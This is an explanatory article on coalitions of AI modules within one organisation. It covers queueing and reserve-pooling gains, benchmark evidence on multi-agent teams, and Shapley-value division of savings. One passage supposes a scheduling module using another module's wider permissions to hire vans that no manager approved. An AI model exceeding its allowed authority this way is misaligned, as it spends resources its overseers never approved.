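# Coalitions of specialised AI modules inside organisations: shared gains, the cost of one compromised module, and the controls that limit it

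## What is a coalition of AI modules inside an organisation?

A coalition of AI modules is a group of two or more specialised AI components inside one organisation that coordinate decisions or share resources for a joint gain. Each module has a single job, such as drawing up staff rotas or forecasting sales. The word "coalition" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent decisions, where it describes parties who may do better together than apart. Computer scientists later borrowed it for groups of interacting programs. The idea has become more important in practice now that organisations deploy modules that run on large language models and can send one another requests in plain English. Modules that coordinate also come to depend on one another, and a module that breaks down or is taken over by an outsider can harm the group more than it ever helped.

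### Three jobs, three kinds of software

A hypothetical delivery company has three modules. The scheduling module (S) assigns drivers to shifts and routes, the resource-allocation module (R) assigns vans to depots and runs, and the analytics module (A) forecasts how many parcels each district will receive. If the company runs them separately, S plans from last month's averages, R may send vans to depots where S has rostered nobody, and only managers see the forecast, on a dashboard. If the company connects them, S and R can both use the forecast to assign drivers and vans. Whether a connection is worthwhile has to be calculated, and the answer can differ for each pair of modules.

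Software for such jobs comes in several kinds. An optimiser takes an objective and a set of constraints and searches for the best solution that satisfies them. For S, let x(d,r) equal 1 if driver d takes route r and 0 otherwise, and let c(d,r) be the cost of that pairing in wages and overtime. The optimiser picks the values of x that minimise the sum of c(d,r) × x(d,r), while giving every route exactly one driver and no driver more than one route. It can choose only the values of x, so if its list of routes is wrong, it will still return an excellent plan for that list.

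A forecasting model estimates an unknown quantity from past data, ideally with a range around the estimate. For example, it might estimate the number of parcels next Thursday from earlier Thursdays, the weather and the holiday calendar. It takes no action, so its errors do harm only when people or other modules use the estimate.

An agent is a module in which a language model works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes the loop in three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools and observes the outcome, then begins again. "Plans" is the report's shorthand for output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. Software around the model, called the harness, turns its text into actions and the results back into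 text. By this definition, a language model that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent. Nobody has to write down an agent's options in advance, which makes it more flexible than an optimiser and harder to predict. The kinds can also be combined, and S may well be an agent that calls an optimiser as one of its tools.

### How modules affect one another

Reid and colleagues call any channel through which one agent affects another a "link". A link can be a call between programs, a message, or a file that one agent writes and another reads. The idea also applies to every kind of module, and four types of link matter in the delivery company.

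The simplest link between modules is a handoff, in which one module passes data, a request or a result to another, as when the analytics module sends S its forecast for Thursday. Optimisers and forecasting models usually exchange numbers in fixed fields. Agents can also hand over free text, and details then go missing. Reid and colleagues give the example of an imaginary contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate sentence that leaves out the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had filled in a form instead, the empty fields would have stopped the booking until it asked the contractor for the missing details.

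Modules can affect one another without exchanging messages. If S and R both read and update the same table of depot opening hours, an entry by one changes the other's plans. This is a link through shared data, or through shared memory where agents keep notes in common. Modules can also be linked through shared capacity, because vans, charging points, computing time and budget are finite. If R commits a van to the northern run, the driver S has rostered in the south has no van.

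The remaining link is delegation, in which one module asks another to act on its behalf, often with the second module's wider permissions. Suppose R is allowed to hire extra vans from an outside firm and S is not. If R carries out hire requests from S, S can in effect spend money that no manager allowed it to spend. Reid and colleagues observe that agents receiving such requests tend to assume the requests already have approval.

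### Designed, negotiated and unplanned coalitions

*A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) describes coalitions as generally short-lived groups that form for a purpose and dissolve when that purpose lapses or too many members leave. A group of modules inside a company may last for years, but it can still be called a coalition. How the group formed matters more than how long it lasts, because its origin determines whether anyone knows it exists.

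Staff may design the coalition. For example, a manager decides that S and R will both use the forecast, and engineers build the connection. People can compare the options by hand when there are few modules. Three modules allow five groupings, from all separate to all together, but ten allow 115,975, so a program has to search them. Horling and Lesser describe a 1999 result by Sandholm and colleagues that limits how many groupings the program must check to guarantee a minimum value. It checks the single group of all n modules and every split into two groups, which makes 2^(n−1) groupings. If no group has a negative value, the best of these is worth at least 1/n of the best possible grouping. For ten modules, the 512 checks take little computation but guarantee only a tenth of the best possible value.

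Modules may instead negotiate under a protocol that staff have written. An early example is the contract net, which Smith published in 1980. A module with a task that it cannot or should not do alone announces the task to the others and states what a bid must contain. Modules that can help submit bids, and the first module picks a winner, which may split up its share and announce the parts in the same way. For example, S could announce that it needs a van for a late run on Thursday, and R and a separate module for rented vehicles could each bid. The protocol is easy to run because no module needs an overview of the whole company, but Horling and Lesser point out that it is short-sighted. S might book the only refrigerated van for parcels that any van could carry, just before the pharmacy round needs it.

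Negotiation can involve more than a single round of bids. The same survey covers 2003 work by Soh and colleagues, who built a system for networks of sensors that track moving objects. Each agent ranked possible partners by their expected usefulness and approached them one at a time with offers and counter-offers, until it had enough members or ran out of candidates. This suited urgent tasks, but it didn't guarantee that the agent would form a good coalition, or any coalition at all.

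A coalition may also arise without anyone intending it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the summary of the Gradient report by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that agents interact on instruction but also incidentally, when they have independent tasks in the same environment. Reid and colleagues describe productivity agents that work for different employees and meet in shared documents, calendars or codebases. Such an encounter becomes a coalition only when the modules adapt to each other and benefit from doing so. Suppose S tends to leave drivers free at the eastern depot on Fridays. R, which adjusts to recent use, starts to park spare vans there. S's optimiser then calculates a lower cost for eastern routes, and S rosters more drivers for them. After two months, each module's plan depends on the other's. Nobody approved the arrangement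 and no document describes it, so an engineer who replaces R may learn of it only when the Friday deliveries fail.

### Pipelines and orchestrators

Connected modules can also work under tighter arrangements than a coalition. In a fixed pipeline, they run in a set order and nothing flows back. The forecast feeds S, and the roster from S feeds R. If R finds too few vans for the roster, it cannot get a different one. Some customer-facing systems that Reid and colleagues describe are close to this. A router agent sends each query to a specialist in a single handoff, with the whole original context attached, and often only one agent is active at a time. This leaves little room for misunderstanding, but it also limits the system's ability to solve problems its designers did not foresee.

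An orchestrator is a module that assigns tasks to other modules and collects their results. Commercial coding agents act as orchestrators when they start several worker agents to handle parts of a programming job in parallel. In Horling and Lesser's terms, this arrangement is a simple hierarchy, in which information travels up and control travels down. Each worker communicates with few others, which keeps large groups manageable. But the module at the top can become a bottleneck, and its failure can disable the whole structure.

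A coalition is typically flat. One member may make commitments for the group, but it does not command the others. Members also keep their own objectives, which is how Horling and Lesser distinguish a coalition from a team, whose members all act to maximise the team's result. In the delivery company, managers judge S on overtime and R on van mileage, and joining a coalition changes neither target. A joint plan that greatly reduces van costs may therefore benefit the company but worsen S's figures. In practice, coalitions overlap with other arrangements. An orchestrator that picks different modules for each job assembles short-lived coalitions by design, and a coalition may contain a pipeline.

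### One organisation governs every module

Unlike a coalition of independent firms, a coalition inside one organisation has a single owner with authority over all its members. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, sets its objectives and permissions, and controls the medium through which the agents interact. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and no single organisation has control over the whole system. In open environments, agents interact through public infrastructure with no central authority.

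The delivery company belongs to the first tier. It can inspect, limit or switch off S, R and the analytics module without anyone else's consent. This is a large advantage over a company whose modules bargain with a supplier's modules. Reid and colleagues list several deployed systems of this kind. Moveworks supplies help-desk agents that classify employees' IT requests, route them to the right team and resolve common ones, such as password resets, without human help. ServiceNow offers an orchestrator that coordinates specialised agents across departments. The telecommunications company Telstra has run a trial in which agents detect an unplanned outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware.

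A company that buys an agent from a vendor stays in this tier, because the company and the vendor jointly deploy that one agent. The company leaves the tier when a customer's agent joins the system, because that agent is independently governed. If a shopper's personal agent begins to negotiate delivery slots with S, for example, the company has authority only over its own side of the exchange.

### How far firms have deployed agents

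The most direct recent figures come from a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Agent use is lower in the functions closest to the delivery company's. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account of the survey, gives 12% for IT, 5% for supply chain and inventory management, and 3% for manufacturing.

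These are self-reports from respondents who are not a cross-section of business. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly uses AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey, found that only 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI of any kind between December 2025 and May 2026. Many businesses that use AI also have few modules to connect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses a supplement to the same Census survey, found that 57% of firms with AI use it in three or fewer functions.

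Evidence on whether the agents work together is thinner, and it conflicts. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,050 IT leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees. They reported an average of 12 agents per organisation, half of them operating in isolation, which would put the other half in some multi-agent system. Reid and colleagues consulted industry representatives and concluded that multi-agent coordination by design was "rare" as of mid-2026. The group they consulted was small (they thank ten people by name). Salesforce sells software for connecting agents, and its survey largely left respondents to decide what counted as a multi-agent system.

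Reports from engineers fit the Australian finding better. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) gathered data on 86 deployed or pilot systems for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Of those whose developers named the main users, 92.5% served people rather than other software, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. More than half of the systems combined several models, but often for reasons such as sending simple subtasks to a cheaper model, which does not make a coalition of modules with separate jobs. The sample relied heavily on the researchers' professional networks, and the field changes enough in a year that the data may be out of date. However, a later survey of 500 enterprises by Infosys and HfS Research, cited in *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026), had a similar result, with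 almost 60% saying that their most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks.

An organisation can accumulate many agents without a joint design. The eye-care company Alcon built more than 900 in under a year, with business and IT staff each making their own, according to Law (2026), in *Salesforce*. Such conditions favour unplanned coalitions, although Law does not report that any formed. None of these surveys and reports describes a firm whose modules chose their own partners, and Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. This evidence suggests that negotiated coalitions are still confined to theory and experiment.

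## When does pooling resources and information produce a gain?

A coalition produces a gain only if its members achieve more together than apart, after accounting for the resources used to coordinate them. Inside an organisation, modules can produce such a gain by sharing capacity, by sharing reserves, or by combining information that is of little use until another module acts on it. A manager can calculate the gains from sharing capacity and reserves before connecting any modules, using arithmetic that long predates AI. Whether several language-model agents outperform one has to be tested by experiment, and the results depend heavily on how much computation the group and the single agent each receive.

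### Shared capacity

Suppose the delivery company has two depots, each with one van for urgent jobs. Each depot receives an average of 0.8 jobs an hour, and a van completes an average of one an hour while it is working. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, covers this case. It assumes that jobs arrive at random, that most are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution), and that vans take them in order of arrival. If λ is the arrival rate and μ is the rate at which a busy van completes jobs, the mean time from request to completion is

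W = 1/(μ − λ) = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 hours.

The job itself takes one hour on average, so the other four hours are waiting.

Now suppose R treats the two vans as one pool. All 1.6 jobs an hour join a single queue, and whichever van is free takes the next one. Each van is still busy for a fraction u = λ/μ = 0.8 of the time, but the mean time becomes

W = 1/(μ(1 − u²)) = 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78 hours.

The average falls by 44% with the same vans and the same job lengths, because a joint queue never leaves a van idle while a job waits. With separate queues, each van is idle 20% of the time and each depot has a job waiting 64% of the time. One van is therefore idle while a job waits at the other depot about 26% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.64).

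The proportional saving is u/(1 + u), so it grows with the workload. If the vans were busy only 20% of the time, pooling would cut the average from 1.25 hours to 1.04, which may not justify the trouble. The formula holds only if either van can serve either depot equally quickly. If the longer drives made every job about 10% longer, jobs in the joint queue would take five hours on average and the gain would disappear.

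Pooling capacity can also produce a gain when nothing is random, because some resources suit some tasks better than others. *Coalition Formation for Resource Co-allocation Using BDI Assignment Agents* (Seow, Sim and Kwek, 2005) gives an example in which three agents each hold one resource for one task. The resources are scored on how well they serve their tasks, and the scores are 14, 6 and 3, a total of 23. Two agents then swap resources, which lowers one score from 6 to 4, raises the other from 3 to 7, and brings the total to 25, the best possible. The agent whose score fell would have had no reason to swap if it had considered only its own task.

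### Shared reserves

Organisations also keep capacity in reserve. Suppose the company's parcel and grocery departments each keep spare van-hours for days when demand exceeds the average. Daily demand in each department has a standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread, of σ = 20 van-hours. If demand is normally distributed, a reserve of z = 1.645 standard deviations is enough on 95% of days. Each department therefore needs 1.645 × 20 = 32.9 spare van-hours, and the two need 65.8 in total.

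A joint reserve can be smaller because a bad day for parcels is often an ordinary day for groceries. How much smaller depends on the correlation ρ between the two demands, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. The variance (the squared standard deviation) of total demand is

σ² + σ² + 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 + ρ).

The joint reserve is therefore zσ√(2(1 + ρ)), against 2zσ for two separate reserves. Dividing one by the other gives √((1 + ρ)/2), so pooling saves a fraction

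1 − √((1 + ρ)/2).

With independent demand, the joint reserve is 46.5 van-hours and the saving is 29%. At a correlation of 0.5 the saving is 13%, at 0.9 it is under 3%, and at 1 there is none, because both departments need their reserves on the same days. Correlation limits the saving however many departments join. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the saving approaches 29% as the number of departments grows but never exceeds it.

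If the two departments' demands are independent, the smaller joint reserve is also slightly safer: it covers total demand on 95% of days, whereas two separate reserves are both sufficient on about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). This result depends on estimating the correlation correctly, and the correlation in ordinary weeks may not hold in December. If it rises to 0.9 at Christmas, the company needs 64.1 van-hours for the same protection. A reserve of 46.5 van-hours would then cover total demand on only 88% of days, and a shortage would affect both departments.

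### Information that changes a decision

A forecast has value only when someone acts on it. Suppose hiring an extra van on a Thursday costs $300. Half of all Thursdays are busy, and a busy Thursday without the extra van costs $1,000 in late deliveries. Without a forecast, the company should hire the van every week, since $300 is less than the expected loss of $500. If the analytics module predicted every busy Thursday correctly, R would hire the van only in those weeks, at an average cost of $150 a week. The perfect forecast would be worth the $150 a week it saves.

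An imperfect forecast saves less, and it can save nothing even when it is right more often than not. If it is correct on 80% of busy and 80% of quiet Thursdays, R still hires a van in half of all weeks, at an average cost of $150 a week. R also misses one busy Thursday every ten weeks, which adds an average of $100 a week. The total is $250, or $50 less than hiring every week. At 70% accuracy, missed days cost an average of $150 a week, so the total is the same as hiring every week and the forecast saves nothing. It also saves nothing, however accurate, if it isn't connected to R or to a person who can hire a van.

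### The value of a coalition

Game theorists summarise such gains with a function v, which gives the value of every possible coalition, measured in the same unit. The table below uses invented figures for the delivery company, in thousands of dollars a week, and A stands for the analytics module. Synergy is a coalition's value minus the total value its members achieve alone.

| Group | Value v | Sum of members alone | Synergy |
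|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| R | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S and R | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| S and A | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| R and A | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| S, R and A | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The full coalition has a synergy of 60 − (10 + 10 + 0) = 40. The synergies of the three pairs add up to 34, so the remaining 6 arises only when all three modules work together. For example, S might roster drivers for the vans that R has moved in response to the forecast.

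The table also shows why a module is hard to value in isolation. A is worth nothing alone, adds 12 to either S or R, and adds 30 when the other two already work together. A manager who looked only at A's results when it works alone would conclude that the company could switch it off.

### Coordination costs

The values in the table are net of the cost of connecting those three modules. Engineers must build and maintain the links, modules spend computing time on messages, and each handoff can lose a detail. If every module deals directly with every other, a group of n modules has n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 3 for three modules, 6 for four and 45 for ten. *Internet of Agentic AI* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) accounts for this in its model of coalitions by subtracting from each member's reward an amount for its effort and an amount for communicating with each partner.

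A larger group can therefore be worth less than a smaller one, even if the added module is useful. Suppose the company considers adding a module that sends messages to customers. The module saves $3,000 a week alone, and connecting it to S, R and A would raise the group's weekly savings by $5,000 before costs. Each of the three new links costs $2,000 a week, so the four connected modules would be worth $60,000 + $5,000 − $6,000 = $59,000 a week. Leaving the new module unconnected would give $60,000 + $3,000 = $63,000. Connecting the four modules through an orchestrator would take four links instead of six, but the orchestrator could become a bottleneck.

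*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) likens the growth of agent systems to that of firms, which benefit from getting larger up to a point, after which further growth hurts them. It recommends comparing designs that differ by one agent and judging the extra agent by its marginal effect, after counting costs such as maintenance.

Experiments on software development suggest where the turning point may lie. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured the tokens, or small units of text, that agents processed while building web applications. The number per agent fell as the group grew, reached its minimum at about eight agents, and then rose again. Total token use rose throughout, so smaller groups used fewer tokens overall, and groups of eight did not necessarily produce the best software.

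### Teams of agents on six benchmarks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether coordination helps language-model agents, covering 260 combinations of task, model and team structure. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same prompts and tools, and aimed to match their computing budgets. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised team, an orchestrator coordinates the agents and checks their results. In a decentralised team, all agents exchange arguments over several rounds, and a hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025.

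The results ranged from a large gain to a severe drop. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's success rate, averaged over models.

| Benchmark and task | One agent | Highest reported change for a team | Lowest reported change for a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent: financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus: finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
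| Workbench: common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft: planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The mean change across all the teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, so the average is almost no help in predicting how a particular team will perform. The results for software repair and command-line work are less precise because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

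Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between finance and planning to whether the work divides into parts. In the finance tasks, one agent could read regulatory news, another could search company filings and a third could examine operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to go through the same sources in turn and often covered too few. The planning tasks, set in Minecraft, were mostly short sequences of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which took a single search, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the team's messages used up budget it needed for the task.

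Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' logs that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These factors describe how mistakes compound during the work. The increase in failed tasks was much smaller, at about 1.1 to 1.3 times by their estimate, and the average success rates in the paper suggest an even smaller effect for most structures. A single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, independent teams failed 63.0%, and the other three structures failed between 52.3% and 54.8%. The error factor did not predict performance once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination.

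Checking appears to reduce some kinds of error. Single agents omitted necessary context in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. But coordination also causes errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule matched 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. One exception was office work, where decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already completed 62.9% of tasks. The statistical term behind the rule also became uncertain when the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks. If the rule holds, the case for using a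 team weakens as models improve.

Larger teams needed many more turns. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, against 27.7 for a centralised team and 44.3 for a hybrid one. Based on a curve fitted to the data, six agents would need about 69 turns and ten about 157. The researchers concluded that when a team has more than three or four members, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little room to reason. But in a separate trial with up to nine agents, teams using the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven, so the limit depends on the model and the task.

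### Riedl's test for synergy

A team may succeed more often simply because it makes more attempts, so a higher success rate does not establish that its agents complement one another. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked instead for synergy in the agents' behaviour. In information theory, synergy is information that several variables provide jointly but not individually. For example, suppose a lamp is on only when two switches are in different positions, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. An observer who sees one switch learns nothing about whether the lamp is on, but an observer who sees both can work it out. This kind of synergy is measured in bits, which have no fixed relation to the dollars in the value table.

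The agents played a guessing game in groups of ten. Each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too high" by lowering their numbers by 5, the sum falls by 50 and may overshoot, so the sum tends to swing back and forth when everyone uses the same strategy. A group does better if some members make large adjustments and others keep their numbers unchanged.

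Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of the tests calculated

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where Vₜ is the group's error in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A positive result means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do, even after adding up what each guess reveals. Riedl compared the results with shuffled data to rule out patterns that would arise by chance.

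The corrected median was above zero under all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of groups passed the test individually at the 5% threshold, no more than chance would produce. The evidence therefore comes from combining many groups. A related test found coordinated behaviour directed at the target only under the prompt to think about others.

It is less clear that synergy improved results. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy (here, the overlap in what the agents' behaviour reveals) predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (p = 0.014). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites this as evidence that performance improves only when both are present. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one interaction in one game, and Riedl warns that the measures are hard to separate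 from performance. The experiment did not compare groups against a single agent. In preliminary runs with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

### One agent with the team's budget

A debate among five agents uses far more computation than one answer from one agent. Asking the same model five times and taking the most common answer also improves accuracy, without any communication. A fair comparison should therefore let the single agent use as much computation as the team, either for longer reasoning or for repeated attempts.

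Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, provides a formula for matching the two. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that is 10 + 10 = 20. The five-agent debate should therefore compete with a vote over 20 answers, not with a single one.

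Whether a team outperforms a single agent often depends on how many attempts or how large a budget the single agent gets. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 paired comparisons in which a team beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with repeated answers from one model. When the single agent had repeated attempts or a matched budget, teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate. Eight of the nine studies favoured the single agent on average, and the ninth favoured teams.

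In a 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues, which the audit includes, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time and a five-agent debate 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a simple vote on the five answers the agents gave before debating was correct 74.7% of the time, so the discussion made the result worse. The vote also used less computation than the debate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model of how this can happen. In each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. Discussion lowers average accuracy whenever the agents start above a/(a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 85% falls to 81% after one round, because so few agents start with a wrong answer that their corrections don't make up for the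 new errors. The model assumes that a and b stay the same however many other agents are correct. That is unlikely to be exactly true, but the model gives one reason why teams might do worse on tasks that a single agent already handles well.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limits on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning before it answers. The questions required several linked facts. At a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens the gap nearly closed, with the single agent at 42.6% and the best team at 42.3%. Teams had a clear advantage only at 100 tokens, which was too few for either to reason usefully.

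Their explanation relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If the agents' messages derive from a context, they cannot contain more information about the correct answer than the context does. An agent that reads the whole context and uses it perfectly can therefore do at least as well as any team that works from the messages. Real models do not use long contexts perfectly, so the theorem does not determine which will do better in practice.

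Dividing the work into roles produced no clear gain in a test with a small model. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, all using the same 7-billion-parameter model. An automated search improved the prompts on both sides, with the same total number of model calls. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within chance. The team used 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0. The planner and the critic never changed what the executor did, and the search eventually left their prompts empty. A larger model might make better use of the roles, but the result suggests that assigning roles is not enough to create complementary skills.

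### Gains that survive an equal budget

The case for using a team is stronger when its members hold different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if the agents' separate evidence adds nothing to what they all have, exchanging messages can't add information about the answer. Communication may still help a model use what it has, but so may more reasoning by a single agent. The theorem doesn't apply when each agent has part of the answer. For example, A has the forecast and R knows where the vans are.

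Having different evidence helps agents only if they pass it on and use it correctly. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, agents with separate pieces of evidence debated a choice between four options. They did better than a vote with a smaller budget, but worse than random guessing and worse than agents that received messages with mismatched content. Very short messages can also waste the information that justified the coalition. *TeamGym* (2026), which tests team decisions on information split among agents, found that the message length limit mattered. In its legal tasks, the largest improvements came when the limit rose from 32 tokens to 128.

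The large gain in financial analysis may also hold when budgets are equal, but the comparison is not strict enough to be sure. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the budgets in the study by Kim and colleagues as approximately matched, because Kim and colleagues controlled them by capping iterations. The teams took between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent. A single agent with the same number of turns might have read more sources and closed part of the gap. The losses in planning are harder to attribute to unequal budgets, since the teams did worse despite taking more turns.

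Teams can also help when the context is badly corrupted. Tran and Kiela replaced some of the text that one model received with random tokens. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30% of it, but a team that worked through the question in steps was clearly ahead at 70%. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. A company's cluttered records probably resemble that condition more than random text.

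A team of agents reviewing work may miss fewer defects but raise more false alarms. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared a single agent with a team on a financial review task. With the three models that missed some defects when working alone, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of what the paper calls masked defects. It also raised more false alarms with every model and used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens. If both kinds of error count equally, the effects largely cancel. A company that loses far more from a missed defect than from an unnecessary check might still prefer the team, although it should first try giving the single agent the same token budget. The strongest case for working alone was Claude Sonnet 5.5, where the single agent caught every defect, while the team missed two and added 15 false alarms.

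Most of these experiments divide one task among copies of one model with the same tools. The delivery company's modules have different data, software and permissions, so its choice is usually between connecting them and keeping them separate. But if one agent could safely read all the data and use all the tools, the company should consider that option too. The gains from shared vans and reserves don't depend on the number of agents. A single optimiser with authority over both vans would achieve the same average of 2.78 hours without negotiation between modules.

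## How can the gain be divided, and will the coalition hold together?

*Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1999) identifies three activities in coalition formation: sorting agents into groups, solving each group's joint problem, and dividing the value among the members. An organisation that owns all its modules can sometimes skip the third. The $60,000 a week that S, R and A save together belongs to the delivery company, however it is divided on paper. If the company replaces the separate targets for overtime and van mileage with a single target for total cost, neither S nor R has an incentive to resist a joint plan, and the company can order the modules to cooperate.

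### Why a single owner may still need to divide the gain

Many organisations keep separate targets because a module, or the department that runs it, controls only part of the result. Suppose the joint plan's savings appear as $54,000 in the van budget and $6,000 in the overtime budget, and A has no budget of its own. S saved $10,000 when it worked alone, so its recorded savings have fallen by $4,000. If engineers retrain S each month on overtime savings, the training will push it away from the joint plan. The overtime manager may also ask to have S disconnected. If A's vendor charges a fee based on recorded savings, it earns nothing for a forecast that the other two modules rely on.

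The company can correct the figures with credits. It could move $17,000 of the recorded savings from R to S and $14,000 from R to A, leaving S and R with $23,000 each and A with $14,000. These credits are a budget entry for a department, may be real money for a vendor, and are a number in the training objective for a module that learns from rewards.

Modules may also control resources directly, such as a quota of computing time or a place in a queue. *A Negotiation-Based Coalition Formation Model for Agents with Incomplete Information* (Soh, 2002) describes agents that share a processor. An agent that runs short first redistributes time among its own processes, then asks the operating system for more. If that request fails, it negotiates with the other agents on the processor. Each agent tries to keep its own share but also has a common objective that requires it to help, though it may refuse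 a request. Soh could leave out much of the cost-benefit calculation that self-interested agents need, because the design makes every agent honest and cooperative. A company can do the same only if it controls how all its modules work.

### The Shapley value

The credits above follow the Shapley value, which gives each member its marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which members could join. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as what a player can expect to add to a randomly formed coalition. The delivery company's members can join in six orders, and the table uses the coalition values from the previous section, in thousands of dollars a week.

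| Order of joining | S adds | R adds | A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, R, A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| S, A, R | 10 | 38 | 12 |
| R, S, A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| R, A, S | 38 | 10 | 12 |
| A, S, R | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| A, R, S | 38 | 22 | 0 |
| Average | 23 | 23 | 14 |

In the first row, S saves 10 alone, R raises the total from 10 to 30, and A raises it from 30 to 60. The general formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. For member i of a coalition of n members, it is

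φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where the sum covers every group C that excludes i, including the empty group, and |C| is the number of members in C. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C join before i.

Shapley (1953), in *A Value for n-Person Games*, showed that this rule, the Shapley value, is the only one that meets four conditions. The payments must add up to the whole value. Members that contribute equally to every group must receive equal payments, and a member that never adds anything must receive nothing. If the company divides van savings and overtime savings separately, each member's two payments must add up to what it would receive from dividing the combined savings.

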